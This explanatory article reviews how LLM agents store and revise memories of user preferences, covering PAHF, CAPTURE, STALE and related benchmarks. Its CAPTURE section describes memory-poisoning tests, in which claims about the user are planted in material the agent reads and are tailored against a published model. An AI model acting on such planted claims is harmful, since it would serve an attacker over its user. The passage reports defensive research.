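# How LLM agents use stored experience to adapt to changing user preferences

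## What an agent's memory stores and how it is reused

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text as input and continues it. An LLM agent is a program that lets an LLM act through tools, for example by tapping a phone screen, calling a web service or editing files. Many agents also keep a persistent memory, which is information stored outside the model that they can use in later sessions. With it, an assistant can order food to a user's taste without asking again, or repeat a task it has already worked out. But users' tastes and software change, so an entry that was correct when written can later lead to a wrong action. A memory can therefore make an agent better, only make it faster, or make it worse.

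### Why a model forgets between sessions

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a model a memory-free function, meaning that anything it did not learn in training has to come from its input. Chat software therefore sends the conversation so far along with each new message. When the session ends and the software stops sending the conversation, the model keeps no record of it. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that rereads the same README file every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

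Developers could train the model further on the agent's experience. According to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), this takes a lot of computation, can damage abilities the model already had ("catastrophic forgetting") and offers no reliable way to undo a mistake. The last problem is serious for personal preferences because training spreads a fact across the weights, where nobody can find and delete it as they would a line in a file.

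The software could instead send the model the entire stored history every time. Some models can now process millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit known as the context window. But *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that such long inputs are expensive to process and that models tend to overlook material in the middle.

The usual compromise is an external store, where the agent keeps entries in files or a database and adds a few of them to the model's input when a request comes in. People can read, correct or delete any entry without changing the model's weights. But something, often the model itself, must decide what to store, what to retrieve and what has expired. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Remember* that these decisions distinguish memory from a long context window or an attached document search, since a system can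 have either without reliable long-term memory.

### What an agent can store

Suppose a user orders weekday lunches through a phone assistant. After a few weeks, the assistant has noted "likes spicy pork" and saved a routine, "reorder the usual", which opens the delivery app, picks the spicy pork noodles and pays. These orders could produce several kinds of memory entries.

| Form | What it holds | In the lunch example |
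| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw trajectory | The full record of what the agent saw and did in one task | Tuesday's order: every screen, every tap, the receipt |
| Note | A short text entry | "likes spicy pork" |
| User profile | A description of the user, drawn from many signals | Spicy food, modest budget, eats at 12:30, works downtown |
| Workflow | A text description of steps, which the agent reads and follows | "Find the restaurant, check the delivery time, then confirm" |
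| Shortcut | A saved sequence of low-level actions that the agent can call as one action | "reorder the usual" |

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) defines a trajectory as a sequence of observation–action pairs, (o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T), and raw storage as the set of all such sequences. The other forms can all be derived from trajectories by omitting information. Many papers use terms from psychology for these forms: episodic memory for what happened (trajectories), semantic memory for what the agent has recorded as true (notes and profiles) and procedural memory for how to act (workflows and shortcuts). The boundaries depend on use, since the same sentence can serve as a fact in one task and an instruction in another.

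Leaving out detail makes an entry easy to reuse but hard to check. One way this happens is consolidation, which rewrites several trajectories or notes into one shorter entry. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and an agent might derive the note "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". If all three corrections concerned letters to one British client, the note loses that information and applies to every document. Workflows carry the same risk. Han and colleagues warn that a procedure that once succeeded because of a quirk in the test environment can be stored as a general skill.

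*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the agent infers from behaviour. A profile entry such as "likes spicy pork" could be either. If the agent inferred it from twenty orders, the user may have ordered the dish because the noodle place that sells it delivers fastest.

Several of these designs go back to 2023. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023), agents wrote critiques of their own failed attempts and read them before trying again. *Generative Agents* (April 2023) gave 25 simulated characters in a virtual town a running record of their observations. The Minecraft agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) saved working programs as reusable skills. In *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, October 2023), a model edited its own notes about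 the user and moved text between its context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between working memory and disk.

### Writing, retrieving, applying and revising

An agent first has to decide what to keep in long-term memory. Han and colleagues want systems to distinguish durable facts, transient preferences, temporary task states and uncertain observations. For an agent ordering lunch, these might be an office address, a wish for something light today, a courier waiting at the north entrance, and a guess that the user dislikes coriander. An agent that stores all four as plain notes will expect next month's courier to be at the north entrance too.

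Once the stored entries no longer fit in the context window, the agent has to choose which ones to show the model. This step is called retrieval, and the standard method uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The agent converts the current request the same way and fetches the entries whose vectors are closest to the request's, often measured by the cosine of the angle between them. "Get me lunch" can therefore retrieve "likes spicy pork" even though the two share no words. Voyager's agent retrieved the five skills whose descriptions were closest to its current plan and situation.

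Similarity in meaning doesn't reliably show whether a memory is still true. The note "Likes spicy pork" matches a lunch request just as closely after the user has given up pork as before. Luo and colleagues point out more generally that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign because it still looks relevant. *Generative Agents* combined similarity with two other scores: importance, which the language model rated from 1 to 10, and recency, which decayed by a factor of 0.995 per hour of game time. But it measured recency from the last retrieval, so a note that an assistant consulted every noon would keep a high recency score no matter how long ago it was written.

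Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agent memory on simulated customer-support, IT and personal-assistant tasks. When a fact had changed since the agent first stored it, an agent using embedding retrieval completed 35% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the domain, while an agent whose store overwrote the old value completed 75% to 100%. Embedding retrieval had returned both the old and new values, with nothing to show which was newer. The agent ran on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but a smaller test with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

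Applying an entry is a separate step because a model can receive the right text and still not act on it. In the same experiment, the agent with embedding retrieval received the latest value in 55 episodes and used it in 30. When an agent calls a shortcut, however, the saved taps run in order without the model reconsidering each one. This saves time, but it also means a shortcut can carry out an outdated preference without interruption.

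An agent can revise a stored entry in several ways besides deleting it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes correcting a false observation from keeping one that was true and marking it as outdated. An agent can also narrow an entry to the situations where it holds. Correcting a stored episode does not change any summary or routine derived from it, so the agent may have to revise those as well.

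### Four kinds of change

The right way to revise the memory store depends on why it doesn't match what the user wants. Sometimes the agent hasn't learned a preference yet. For example, if the user has always disliked coriander but never mentioned it, the agent needs to add a new entry, but the existing entries are still correct.

When a preference doesn't apply in one context, the agent should keep it in memory but not act on it there. For example, a user who likes spicy pork might order tofu on the day a vegetarian colleague joins for lunch. The stored preference "likes spicy pork" is still true, but the agent should not use it for this meal. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark, isolates this situation by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the circumstances.

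If a delivery app moves its reorder button or a restaurant closes, the agent's note about what the user wants is still correct, but its saved routine for placing the order no longer works. The failure may be easy to notice, as when the agent taps where the button used to be and nothing happens.

A lasting preference change can leave the agent with stale memories, which are entries that were correct when the agent wrote them but no longer are. If the user stops eating pork, both the note "likes spicy pork" and the routine "reorder the usual" become stale. Even if the user tells the agent about the change and the agent rewrites the note as "does not eat pork", the routine still selects the pork noodles. A search for entries to correct may miss the routine because its name does not contain the word "pork". The app has not changed, so the routine runs without an error, charges the card and orders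 the wrong lunch. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes linking a routine to the orders and notes behind it, which would give the agent a reason to check the routine when a note changes.

Users often do not announce a change, which makes these cases hard to tell apart. A single tofu order could reflect an exception, a lasting change or a preference the agent had never learned. An agent that rewrites its notes immediately will lose a preference the user still has if the order was an exception, but one that waits for more evidence will keep ordering pork if the change was lasting. Asking the user settles the question but interrupts them. Some designs record the uncertainty in the memory entry itself. *HabitusMem* (2026), for example, stores how credible each preference is, where it applies and whether the user has changed or withdrawn it.

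### What memory can improve, and how to tell

Memory can help an agent get more tasks right, finish them in fewer steps or tokens, or ask the user fewer questions, but one gain does not imply another. If an assistant already orders the right noodles by going through the app screen by screen, a stored "reorder the usual" routine makes it faster but no more accurate. If the user later gives up pork, the routine is just as fast and still asks no questions, even though it should now check the order with the user.

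In the coding tests of *MemGym* (2026), agents used memory to condense the earlier parts of a long task. This shortened the text the model had to process by a factor of 1.32 to 1.47, but the agents did not solve more problems, and weaker models solved somewhat fewer. Memory did raise the accuracy of the model Claude Haiku 4.5, by 8.7 points in customer-service dialogues and 4.3 points in web tasks. The paper's explanation is that a coding agent can reread the files, whereas what someone said forty turns ago is hard to reconstruct. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether agents can spare users effort by learning how they want to be assisted. Agents with retrieval-based memory were no better at choosing how to assist than an agent without memory.

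Memory also adds running costs, so an agent that saves taps can spend more on tokens. On Mishra and Mishra's easiest customer-support tasks, an episode cost 0.046 cents without memory, 0.066 cents with a store of facts and 0.126 cents when the agent reread every earlier transcript.

To know what memory contributed, one needs a no-memory baseline: the same agent on the same tasks without access to stored experience. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* writes the contribution as

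ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t),

where P is performance at point t in a series of tasks, first with the accumulated memory and then with the memory cleared. Everything else, including the model, the tools and the computing budget, should stay the same. Success rates alone, meaning the share of tasks completed correctly, can badly mislead. Mishra and Mishra's agent completed 83% to 100% of self-contained tasks with no memory at all, and none of the tasks that needed a fact from an earlier session. A test made up mostly of self-contained tasks would give a good score to an agent whose memory was useless.

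Voyager's best-known result is that it reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than earlier systems. This figure compares it with AutoGPT, which needed 92 rounds of prompting on average against Voyager's 6. AutoGPT lacked Voyager's skill library, but it also lacked its method of choosing tasks and its check on whether they had succeeded, so the comparison doesn't isolate the library's effect. Without the library, Voyager needed 7 rounds for wooden tools, 9 for stone and 29 for iron, compared with 6, 11 and 21 with it. The library's benefit was clearer on four unfamiliar tasks in a new world. For example, making a compass took 18 rounds with it and 26 without, and a golden sword took 18 with it and 30 without. Both versions nearly always completed these tasks eventually, so most of the measured gain was in speed. Each task had only three trials, so the smaller differences may be noise.

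Reflexion offers a cleaner test of accuracy. Its baseline agent could also retry household tasks in a text-based simulation, but without written critiques. It stopped improving after six or seven attempts, while the agent that read up to three of its own critiques went on to complete 130 of 134 tasks. MemGPT's comparison is narrower. GPT-4's accuracy on questions about earlier conversations rose from 32.1% to 92.5%, but the baseline already had a summary of those conversations. The gain therefore comes from searching the full record instead of reading a summary that leaves out details, and the comparison doesn't show how an agent with no history would perform.

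Comparison with a no-memory baseline also shows when memory does harm, which a success rate alone would hide. According to *EvoMemBench* (2026), memory can hurt performance when it brings in irrelevant evidence, loses details through compression or carries a procedure into an environment where it does not fit. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that over a long enough period, an agent whose store nobody maintains can do worse than one with no memory. For example, an assistant with no memory has to ask what the user wants for lunch and is told tofu, while one that relies on an outdated note and routine orders pork without asking.

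## Learning a user's preferences from questions and corrections

An agent can learn what a user wants by asking before it acts, or by acting and letting the user correct it. Asking can prevent a mistake, but only if the agent realises there is something it doesn't know. Corrections help even when the agent was certain, though they come after the mistake. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent called PAHF that uses both. They worked out how many errors such an agent should make, then tested it on simulated users whose preferences change halfway through.

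### How PAHF turns replies into notes

PAHF keeps a separate set of short notes for each user. When a request arrives, the agent retrieves the notes whose embeddings are closest to the request and the scene, and a language model condenses them to what is relevant to the task. If the request is still ambiguous, the agent asks the user and stores the answer before acting. If the user then objects to what the agent did, the agent stores the correction too.

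The paper's example is a household robot that serves a user called Kate. On the first day the robot has no notes, so it asks which drink Kate prefers and learns that it is Coke. On the second day Kate is sleepy. The robot finds its note and brings a Coke, but Kate explains that she prefers tea when sleepy, an exception the robot hadn't learned. On the third day it brings tea, as its notes now suggest, but Kate has switched to coffee, a lasting change in her preference. The robot had no reason to ask first on either the second or third day.

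The agent stores answers and corrections in the same way. A language model first checks whether the reply contains personal information, which filters out a mere "thank you". It then shortens the reply to a note, and the agent looks for the most similar note in memory. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, τ, the model merges the two notes, and the result replaces the old one. Otherwise the agent adds a new note. For example, "Now likes Sprite most" should be similar enough to "favourite drink is Coke" to revise it, while a remark about where Kate keeps the mugs should become a new note.

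If the threshold is too high, the old and new favourites end up side by side, and the agent may retrieve both. If it is too low, the model may merge an exception into the general rule and lose one of them. A dialogue in the paper's appendix may show such a loss. The agent's notes on a user called Avery list herbal tea as the favourite drink and iced tea for when Avery is thirsty. Avery then reports a switch to coffee, and the agent's next summary mentions only coffee. Either the merge deleted the iced tea exception, or the summary left it out because Avery wasn't thirsty at the time.

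### How many errors to expect

Liang and colleagues model the agent's work as T requests, or rounds. Each round has one correct action, and the loss L_t is 0 if the agent chooses it and 1 otherwise. The user's preferences change at most K times. A round is ambiguous if even the best guess from what the agent knows would be wrong with probability at least ε₀, for a fixed ε₀ > 0. The fraction of ambiguous rounds is γ. On an ambiguous round, the agent may ask up to k questions, each with m possible answers. O(x) means at most some constant times x, and Ω(x) means at least some constant times x.

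Proposition 1 covers the case where the user's preferences change at least once and no round is ambiguous (γ = 0). An agent that never learns from corrections then makes Ω(T) errors on average, so its errors keep growing with the number of requests. An agent that updates its notes after the first error following each change makes only O(K) errors, a bound that grows with the number of changes.

The proof assumes two drinks and a single switch in which one the user prefers, equally likely to happen at any of T rounds. The requests look the same before and after the switch, so without corrections the agent's choices can't depend on when it happened. The user has switched by round t with probability t/T, so serving the old drink is wrong with that probability and serving the new one is wrong with probability 1 − t/T. The agent does best by serving the old drink for the first half of the rounds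 and the new one for the second, which still produces about T/4 errors on average, or 25 in 100 rounds. Always serving the old drink produces about 50. With corrections, the first error after the switch reveals the right drink, and the agent makes no more errors until the next switch.

Proposition 2 concerns fixed preferences that the agent doesn't fully know. An agent that never asks makes Ω(γT) errors, because it has at least an ε₀ chance of error in each of the γT ambiguous rounds. Asking k well-chosen questions, each with m answers, reduces this to O(γT·m^(−k)), because each question, as in the game Twenty Questions, cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of its previous value.

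Adding the two kinds of error gives the paper's main theorem. An agent that asks on ambiguous rounds and updates after the first error following each switch makes, on average,

O(K + γT·m^(−k))

errors. Take 100 requests, two switches, 30% ambiguous rounds and two questions with three answers each, and set the hidden constants to 1. The result is 2 + 0.3 × 100 / 3² = 2 + 30/9, or about 5 errors. With one question per ambiguous round it would be 12, and with none it would be 32. Further questions can shrink only the second term, so the two errors caused by switches remain.

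### What the bound takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the user corrects the first error after a switch, that the correction is true, and that it tells the agent everything it needs until the next switch. The paper's experiments don't fit the last assumption well. Each simulated household user has rules in nine categories, including drinks, snacks and storage, and the researchers reversed all of them at once. When a user asks for coffee instead of tea, the agent learns nothing about which shelf to use. K must therefore be the number of rules that change, not the number of switches. In the shopping tests, the user's correction identifies only the feature that made a product unacceptable, which may not be enough for the agent to know which product to buy.

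Real users also let errors pass. If a user corrects each error with probability p, the agent makes 1/p errors on average before it learns of a switch. An agent expected to make two errors with a user who corrects every one would therefore make eight with a user who corrects one in four. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes how an agent sees users reject poor suggestions but can't tell, when it stays silent, whether they needed help. An agent that measures success by acceptance will favour moments when people readily say yes.

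The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that the agent never asks when a round is unambiguous, so the result describes an agent that treats its notes as settled. It doesn't show that questions can't reveal a change. In the example with two drinks, an agent that knew a switch could come at any time would be close to 50% unsure around the middle rounds. Those rounds would be ambiguous by the paper's definition, so the agent could ask. An agent that occasionally asked "Do you still like Coke?" could catch a change before making an error, although it would sometimes interrupt the user unnecessarily.

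The bound doesn't account for the burden of these interruptions. In the worked example, reducing the errors from 32 to 5 takes up to 60 questions. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused PAHF's tasks but subtracted 0.08 from an agent's score for each question and 0.15 for each correction. With those penalties, the 32 corrections subtract 4.8 points. Asking one question per ambiguous round lowers the total penalty to 4.2, but asking two raises it to 5.6, so the second question adds more to the penalty than it removes. That calculation leaves out the harm done by the wrong action itself, which for a paid order could easily justify another question.

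Their own experiments show how much depends on such prices. They tested a system called FABLE, which learns for each user when to consult memory, when to ask and how to respond. In the household tasks, a version that started without any information about the user's preferences had the highest score, 0.647, but completed only 5.2% of the tasks. The full version scored 0.621 and completed 7.8%. (The experimental set-up differs too much from PAHF's to compare the success rates.)

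### Tests before and after a change

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with 40 simulated users in household tasks and 20 in online shopping. A language model played each household user by following a description of preferences with many exceptions. Alex, for example, normally wants black coffee, but herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. In the shopping tasks, the agent chose one of three products or bought nothing. A product was acceptable only if every listed feature suited the user, and many wrong products failed on a single feature. A language model answered the agent's shopping questions, and a fixed program judged the purchase.

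The experiment had four phases, each with 30 tasks per household user and 45 per shopper. In phase 1, the agent started with an empty memory and went through the tasks several times, learning from the users' replies. Phase 2 tested it on new tasks without feedback, so it had to rely on what it had stored. Phase 3 repeated the phase 1 tasks, but the users' preferences had changed. For example, Alex now wanted an energy drink when drowsy. Phase 4 tested the agent on the new preferences, again without feedback.

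The researchers compared PAHF with an agent that had no memory, one that could only ask questions, and one that could only receive corrections. All four ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives their success rates in the two tests.

| Test | No memory | Questions only | Corrections only | PAHF (both) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household, before the change (phase 2) | 32.3% ± 0.4 | 54.1% ± 1.1 | 67.9% ± 1.5 | 70.5% ± 1.7 |
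| Household, after the change (phase 4) | 44.8% ± 0.5 | 35.7% ± 1.0 | 68.3% ± 1.2 | 68.8% ± 1.3 |
| Shopping, before the change (phase 2) | 27.8% ± 0.2 | 34.4% ± 0.5 | 38.9% ± 0.5 | 41.3% ± 0.8 |
| Shopping, after the change (phase 4) | 27.0% ± 0.4 | 56.0% ± 0.7 | 66.9% ± 0.8 | 70.3% ± 1.1 |

(The paper's prose gives 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change. Its table and the *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* project page both place them before it.)

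In the household tasks, memory raised the score of the agent that could only ask questions by 21.8 points before users' preferences changed, but lowered it by 9.1 points afterward. Once the agent had notes about a user, it no longer saw any ambiguity in the requests, so it rarely asked questions and kept acting on preferences the user had given up.

The agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%, even though it couldn't have learned anything. The new preferences were probably easier to guess, since an energy drink is a more obvious choice for a drowsy person than herbal tea. This makes the stale notes look worse than they would have if both sets of preferences had been equally predictable. But the notes still led the agent away from answers it could have guessed.

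Corrections account for nearly all of PAHF's recovery after users' preferences changed. PAHF was then only half a point ahead of the corrections-only agent in the household tasks, which is less than the uncertainty in either figure, and 3.4 points ahead in shopping. Questions helped more at the start, when the agents had no information about users' preferences. Agents that could ask questions made far fewer errors on their first pass through the tasks, whereas the corrections-only agent had to guess and then learn from corrections to its mistakes.

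In the shopping test after the preference change, the questions-only agent scored 56.0%, much better than the 27.0% for the agent without memory. Liang and colleagues don't explain why this differs from the household result. Each product has several features and the agent could ask only one question per task, so its notes may have had enough gaps to keep it asking and learning. Buying nothing may also have been the right answer more often in the later test. An agent with outdated notes would then find no product that matched them and correctly decline to buy. All three agents with memory improved by more than 20 points between the two shopping tests, so the second was probably easier for any agent that had notes. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to adaptation alone.

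The researchers found the same pattern in the household test when they changed the models. With the stronger GPT-4.1 as the agent, the questions-only version fell from 52.8% to 35.1% after users' preferences changed, while the version without memory reached 44.8%. With GPT-4.1 simulating the users instead, the questions-only version fell from 57.8% to 30.4%, compared with 42.7% for the version without memory. Replacing the software that stored and searched the notes made little difference.

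A better model alone would not have solved this problem, because the household users gave no sign of the change before the agent acted. When users do drop hints, models have a different problem. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had three people choose between possible replies in each of 500 dialogues. When a preference was settled, people chose replies that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When later remarks had made it uncertain, they did so only 8.5% of the time, and most of their other choices were split almost evenly between checking the old preference, asking an open question and offering options.

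Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, often failed to adjust in this way. When the preference was uncertain, 59% of their replies still mainly acted on the old preference. The models could usually recognise a suitable reply, picking one 82.4% of the time from four candidates, two of which were suitable. But without guidance, they wrote one only 36.9% of the time. When the researchers specified the strategy, the models followed it on 95% of turns. General instructions about when to use each strategy worked less well because they also made the models more hesitant about settled preferences.

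### When a correction is not a change

PAHF's simulated users made corrections unusually easy to interpret. When Avery sends back the herbal tea, Avery explains that it used to be the favourite but coffee has taken its place. A real user who rejects a drink may want something else only today, or may be joking. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no specific method for handling mistaken or inconsistent feedback. Under the assumptions of their theorem, each false update adds one error, because the agent acts on the wrong note until the user corrects it again. Five false updates would roughly double the five errors in the worked example.

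Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, tested how well different memory systems separate genuine changes from false ones. They generated 2,400 conversations with simulated users and kept 480 of them for the final test. Some contained genuine changes of four kinds:

- **Abrupt:** a single event replaces the old preference.
- **Gradual:** the preference shifts over three to five pieces of evidence.
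- **Recurring:** the user switches two or three times between the same two preferences.
- **Context-dependent:** two preferences hold at once, each in its own area, such as brief answers in morning meetings and detailed ones in design reviews.

In other conversations, the user was sarcastic, mistyped something or gave only weak evidence, and the correct response was to leave the memory unchanged. Another group of conversations contained claims about the user that someone else had planted in material the agent read.

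The CAPTURE system uses a small trained model to decide what to do with a statement that conflicts with its notes. It can keep the old note, add a new one, restrict the old one to a particular context, replace it, set the new claim aside or ask the user. A claim set aside can't affect the agent's replies, and it expires after 14 days if nothing confirms it. Overwriting a long-standing preference takes two confident statements in separate sessions or three in the same one.

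The researchers compared CAPTURE with simpler rules. Recency RAG favours the most recent information. StateMem replaces a note whenever a new statement contradicts it, much as PAHF does after a correction. Provenance-only accepts a change only if it appears in the user's own messages. In the table, "genuine changes followed" is the share of real changes that the agent's replies reflected, and "false updates" is the share of jokes, typos and weak hints that entered its active memory. The other columns show regret, which is how much worse the agent's choice was than the best of 32 possible replies, where 0 is perfect.

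| Memory system | Genuine changes followed | False updates | Regret: abrupt | Regret: gradual | Regret: recurring | Regret: context-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recency RAG | 85.7% | 41.2% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| StateMem | 81.5% | 24.1% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Provenance-only | 74.1% | 19.6% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

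Recency RAG followed the most genuine changes, but it also stored two in five of the statements it should have ignored. CAPTURE followed about two percentage points fewer genuine changes and made less than a quarter as many false updates. After an abrupt change, when the old preference no longer applies, both systems had a regret of 0.26. CAPTURE did better when the old preference was likely to return or still applied in another context. After context-dependent changes, it restricted where the old note applied in 71% of cases, while StateMem, which cannot record where a preference holds, could usually only overwrite the note.

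Much of this advantage came from training on labelled examples. A more conventional neural network with a simpler memory, trained on the same examples, followed 82.1% of genuine changes and had a false-update rate of 12.4%. The labels came from the program that generated the conversations, so a trained system could have learned patterns specific to that program. People who independently labelled 720 of the events agreed with the program 83.6% of the time.

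Checking where a statement came from does little against jokes and typos, since these come from the user too. It helps more with planted claims, but Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that considers only a statement's source and the time since the old note was last confirmed. Let δ measure how much genuine changes and planted claims differ in source and elapsed time, from 0 if their distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The share of planted claims that the rule accepts and the share of genuine changes that it rejects must add up to at least 1 − δ. In a matched set of conversations, δ was about 0.34, so the two error rates had to total at least about 66%. Provenance-only accepted 21% of the planted claims and rejected 46% of the genuine changes.

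In the main test, CAPTURE acted on 11.5% of planted claims, compared with 20.0% for Provenance-only. But when the researchers tailored the claims to CAPTURE's published model, it acted on 24.7%, about the same as the 22.1% for Provenance-only under the same kind of attack.

### When a question is worth asking

A question can get around the limit on fixed rules because it gives the agent new information. Hossain and colleagues derive a condition for asking whether a change is genuine. Let e be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, κ the cost of the question and ε the probability that the answer is misleading. Asking is worthwhile when

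e > κ + ε.

They measured a cost of 0.094 and an answer error of 0.08, which add up to 0.174. With these figures, the agent should ask whenever it is less than about 83% sure. They warn that their cost measure may not be on the same scale as the errors, so the threshold is only an illustration.

Under this rule, CAPTURE can ask a question when a new statement contradicts a preference it has stored, whereas PAHF asks when it lacks a preference. CAPTURE asked in 7.8% of interactions, and 79% of its questions came at moments that called for one. When it could not ask, the share of genuine preference changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points. StateMem gained less from a similar number of questions. Asking raised its share from 81.5% to 82.4%, and only 56% of its questions came at moments that called for one.

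The rule still triggers only when there is evidence of a change. If Kate switches from tea to coffee without mentioning it, CAPTURE has no contradiction to ask about until she complains.

To test whether the results held for real people, the researchers had 40 participants use an assistant without personal memory for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. The participants labelled each preference that the software extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. The researchers then replayed the conversations through each memory system. In paired comparisons with an assistant that had no personalisation, judges preferred the replies from CAPTURE 67.5% of the time and those from StateMem 63.0%, a difference of 4.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 8.0). The replay somewhat favoured CAPTURE, because the participant's own label answered every question it asked.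 The labels also covered only preferences that the software had found, so the replay can't show how many the software missed.

CAPTURE's advantage also depends on how many false changes an agent encounters. On HorizonBench, an independent set of simulated histories with changing preferences and no planted claims, Recency RAG revised its beliefs correctly 79% of the time and CAPTURE 78%. In the researchers' own test, most of the genuine changes that CAPTURE missed were ones the user had only hinted at.

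## Do assistants notice when a preference has changed?

PAHF and CAPTURE revise a note when the user corrects the agent or says something that contradicts the note. But users often reveal a change less directly, such as by mentioning a new job or an injury without saying that it has changed what they want. An assistant that inferred the change could adapt before making a mistake. Otherwise, it would keep using the old note, since the user never contradicted it.

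### Changes that users imply but never state

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute shouldn't suggest the bike. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, in which a new observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly denying it. Some of these conflicts are direct, such as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. Others, like the broken leg, are knock-on conflicts, where a change in one part of the user's life undermines a belief about another.

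The researchers had a language model write 400 such scenarios and human experts review and edit them. They hid each scenario in up to 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation, then asked three questions about it. The first tested whether the system recognised the change ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). The second assumed the old situation still held, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that the system could answer well only by applying the change. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for direct conflicts and the second is for knock-on conflicts.

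| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false premise | Applies the change | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the history | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reading the history | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading a shortened history | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
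| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the direct changes when asked outright, but when the request assumed that nothing had changed, it usually accepted the assumption. This matters because users often build assumptions into their requests.

LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the recognition questions, but GPT-4o-mini answered 56.1% of those questions wrongly. The problem started when LightMem stored the new observation. It found the matching old entry among the three closest in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory, and the old one ranked first for 88.2% of the recognition questions.

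CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, resolves such conflicts as it stores new information. A language model looks for old entries in any area of the user's life that the new information could affect, including areas the user didn't mention. It keeps each entry, marks it as stale, replaces it or records that the current state is unknown. When a request assumes something stale, the system blocks the assumption. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM applied the change less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did when given the whole history.

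All 1,200 questions concern a belief that has expired, so a system that treated every old note as outdated could do well on the recognition and false-premise questions. The scores don't show how many valid memories CUPMEM would retire by mistake, the kind of error that CAPTURE's false-update rate measures. The user may also want to cycle again once the broken leg heals, which is a reason to suspend the cycling note instead of deleting it.

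### Inferring a preference from a life event

A broken leg rules out cycling for practical reasons, but many preferences depend on events more loosely. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. She never states the new preference. An assistant that answers her next question with more questions has correctly remembered her old preference but failed to update it.

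To build the test, the researchers used a program to keep a hidden record of each simulated user's preferences and language models to write conversations that fit it. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, a model invents the event and clearly different values for two to five related preferences. A short conversation then mentions the event but not the new values, which later conversations may reveal. The researchers therefore know what changed, when and why. The test covers six months of conversation for each of 360 users, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user.

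Li and colleagues based the 15% figure on a 13-week study of 160 people. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale. They rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points. That share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7% at two points and falling to 6.6% at four. It also includes any changes that would have happened without the event. The participants were nearly all under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

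These data suggest that an assistant shouldn't assume too much from a life event. Events that counted as changes shifted an average of 2.61 of the six preferences. The chance that a given event shifted any one preference was therefore about 0.175 × 2.61 / 6, or 8%, even though participants had picked the six as likely to be affected. Hossain and colleagues' illustrative figures make a question worthwhile only at about 17%, so the event alone wouldn't justify asking about each preference. But many of these events were ordinary plans for the next fortnight, and a larger event, such as becoming a chief executive, may change more.

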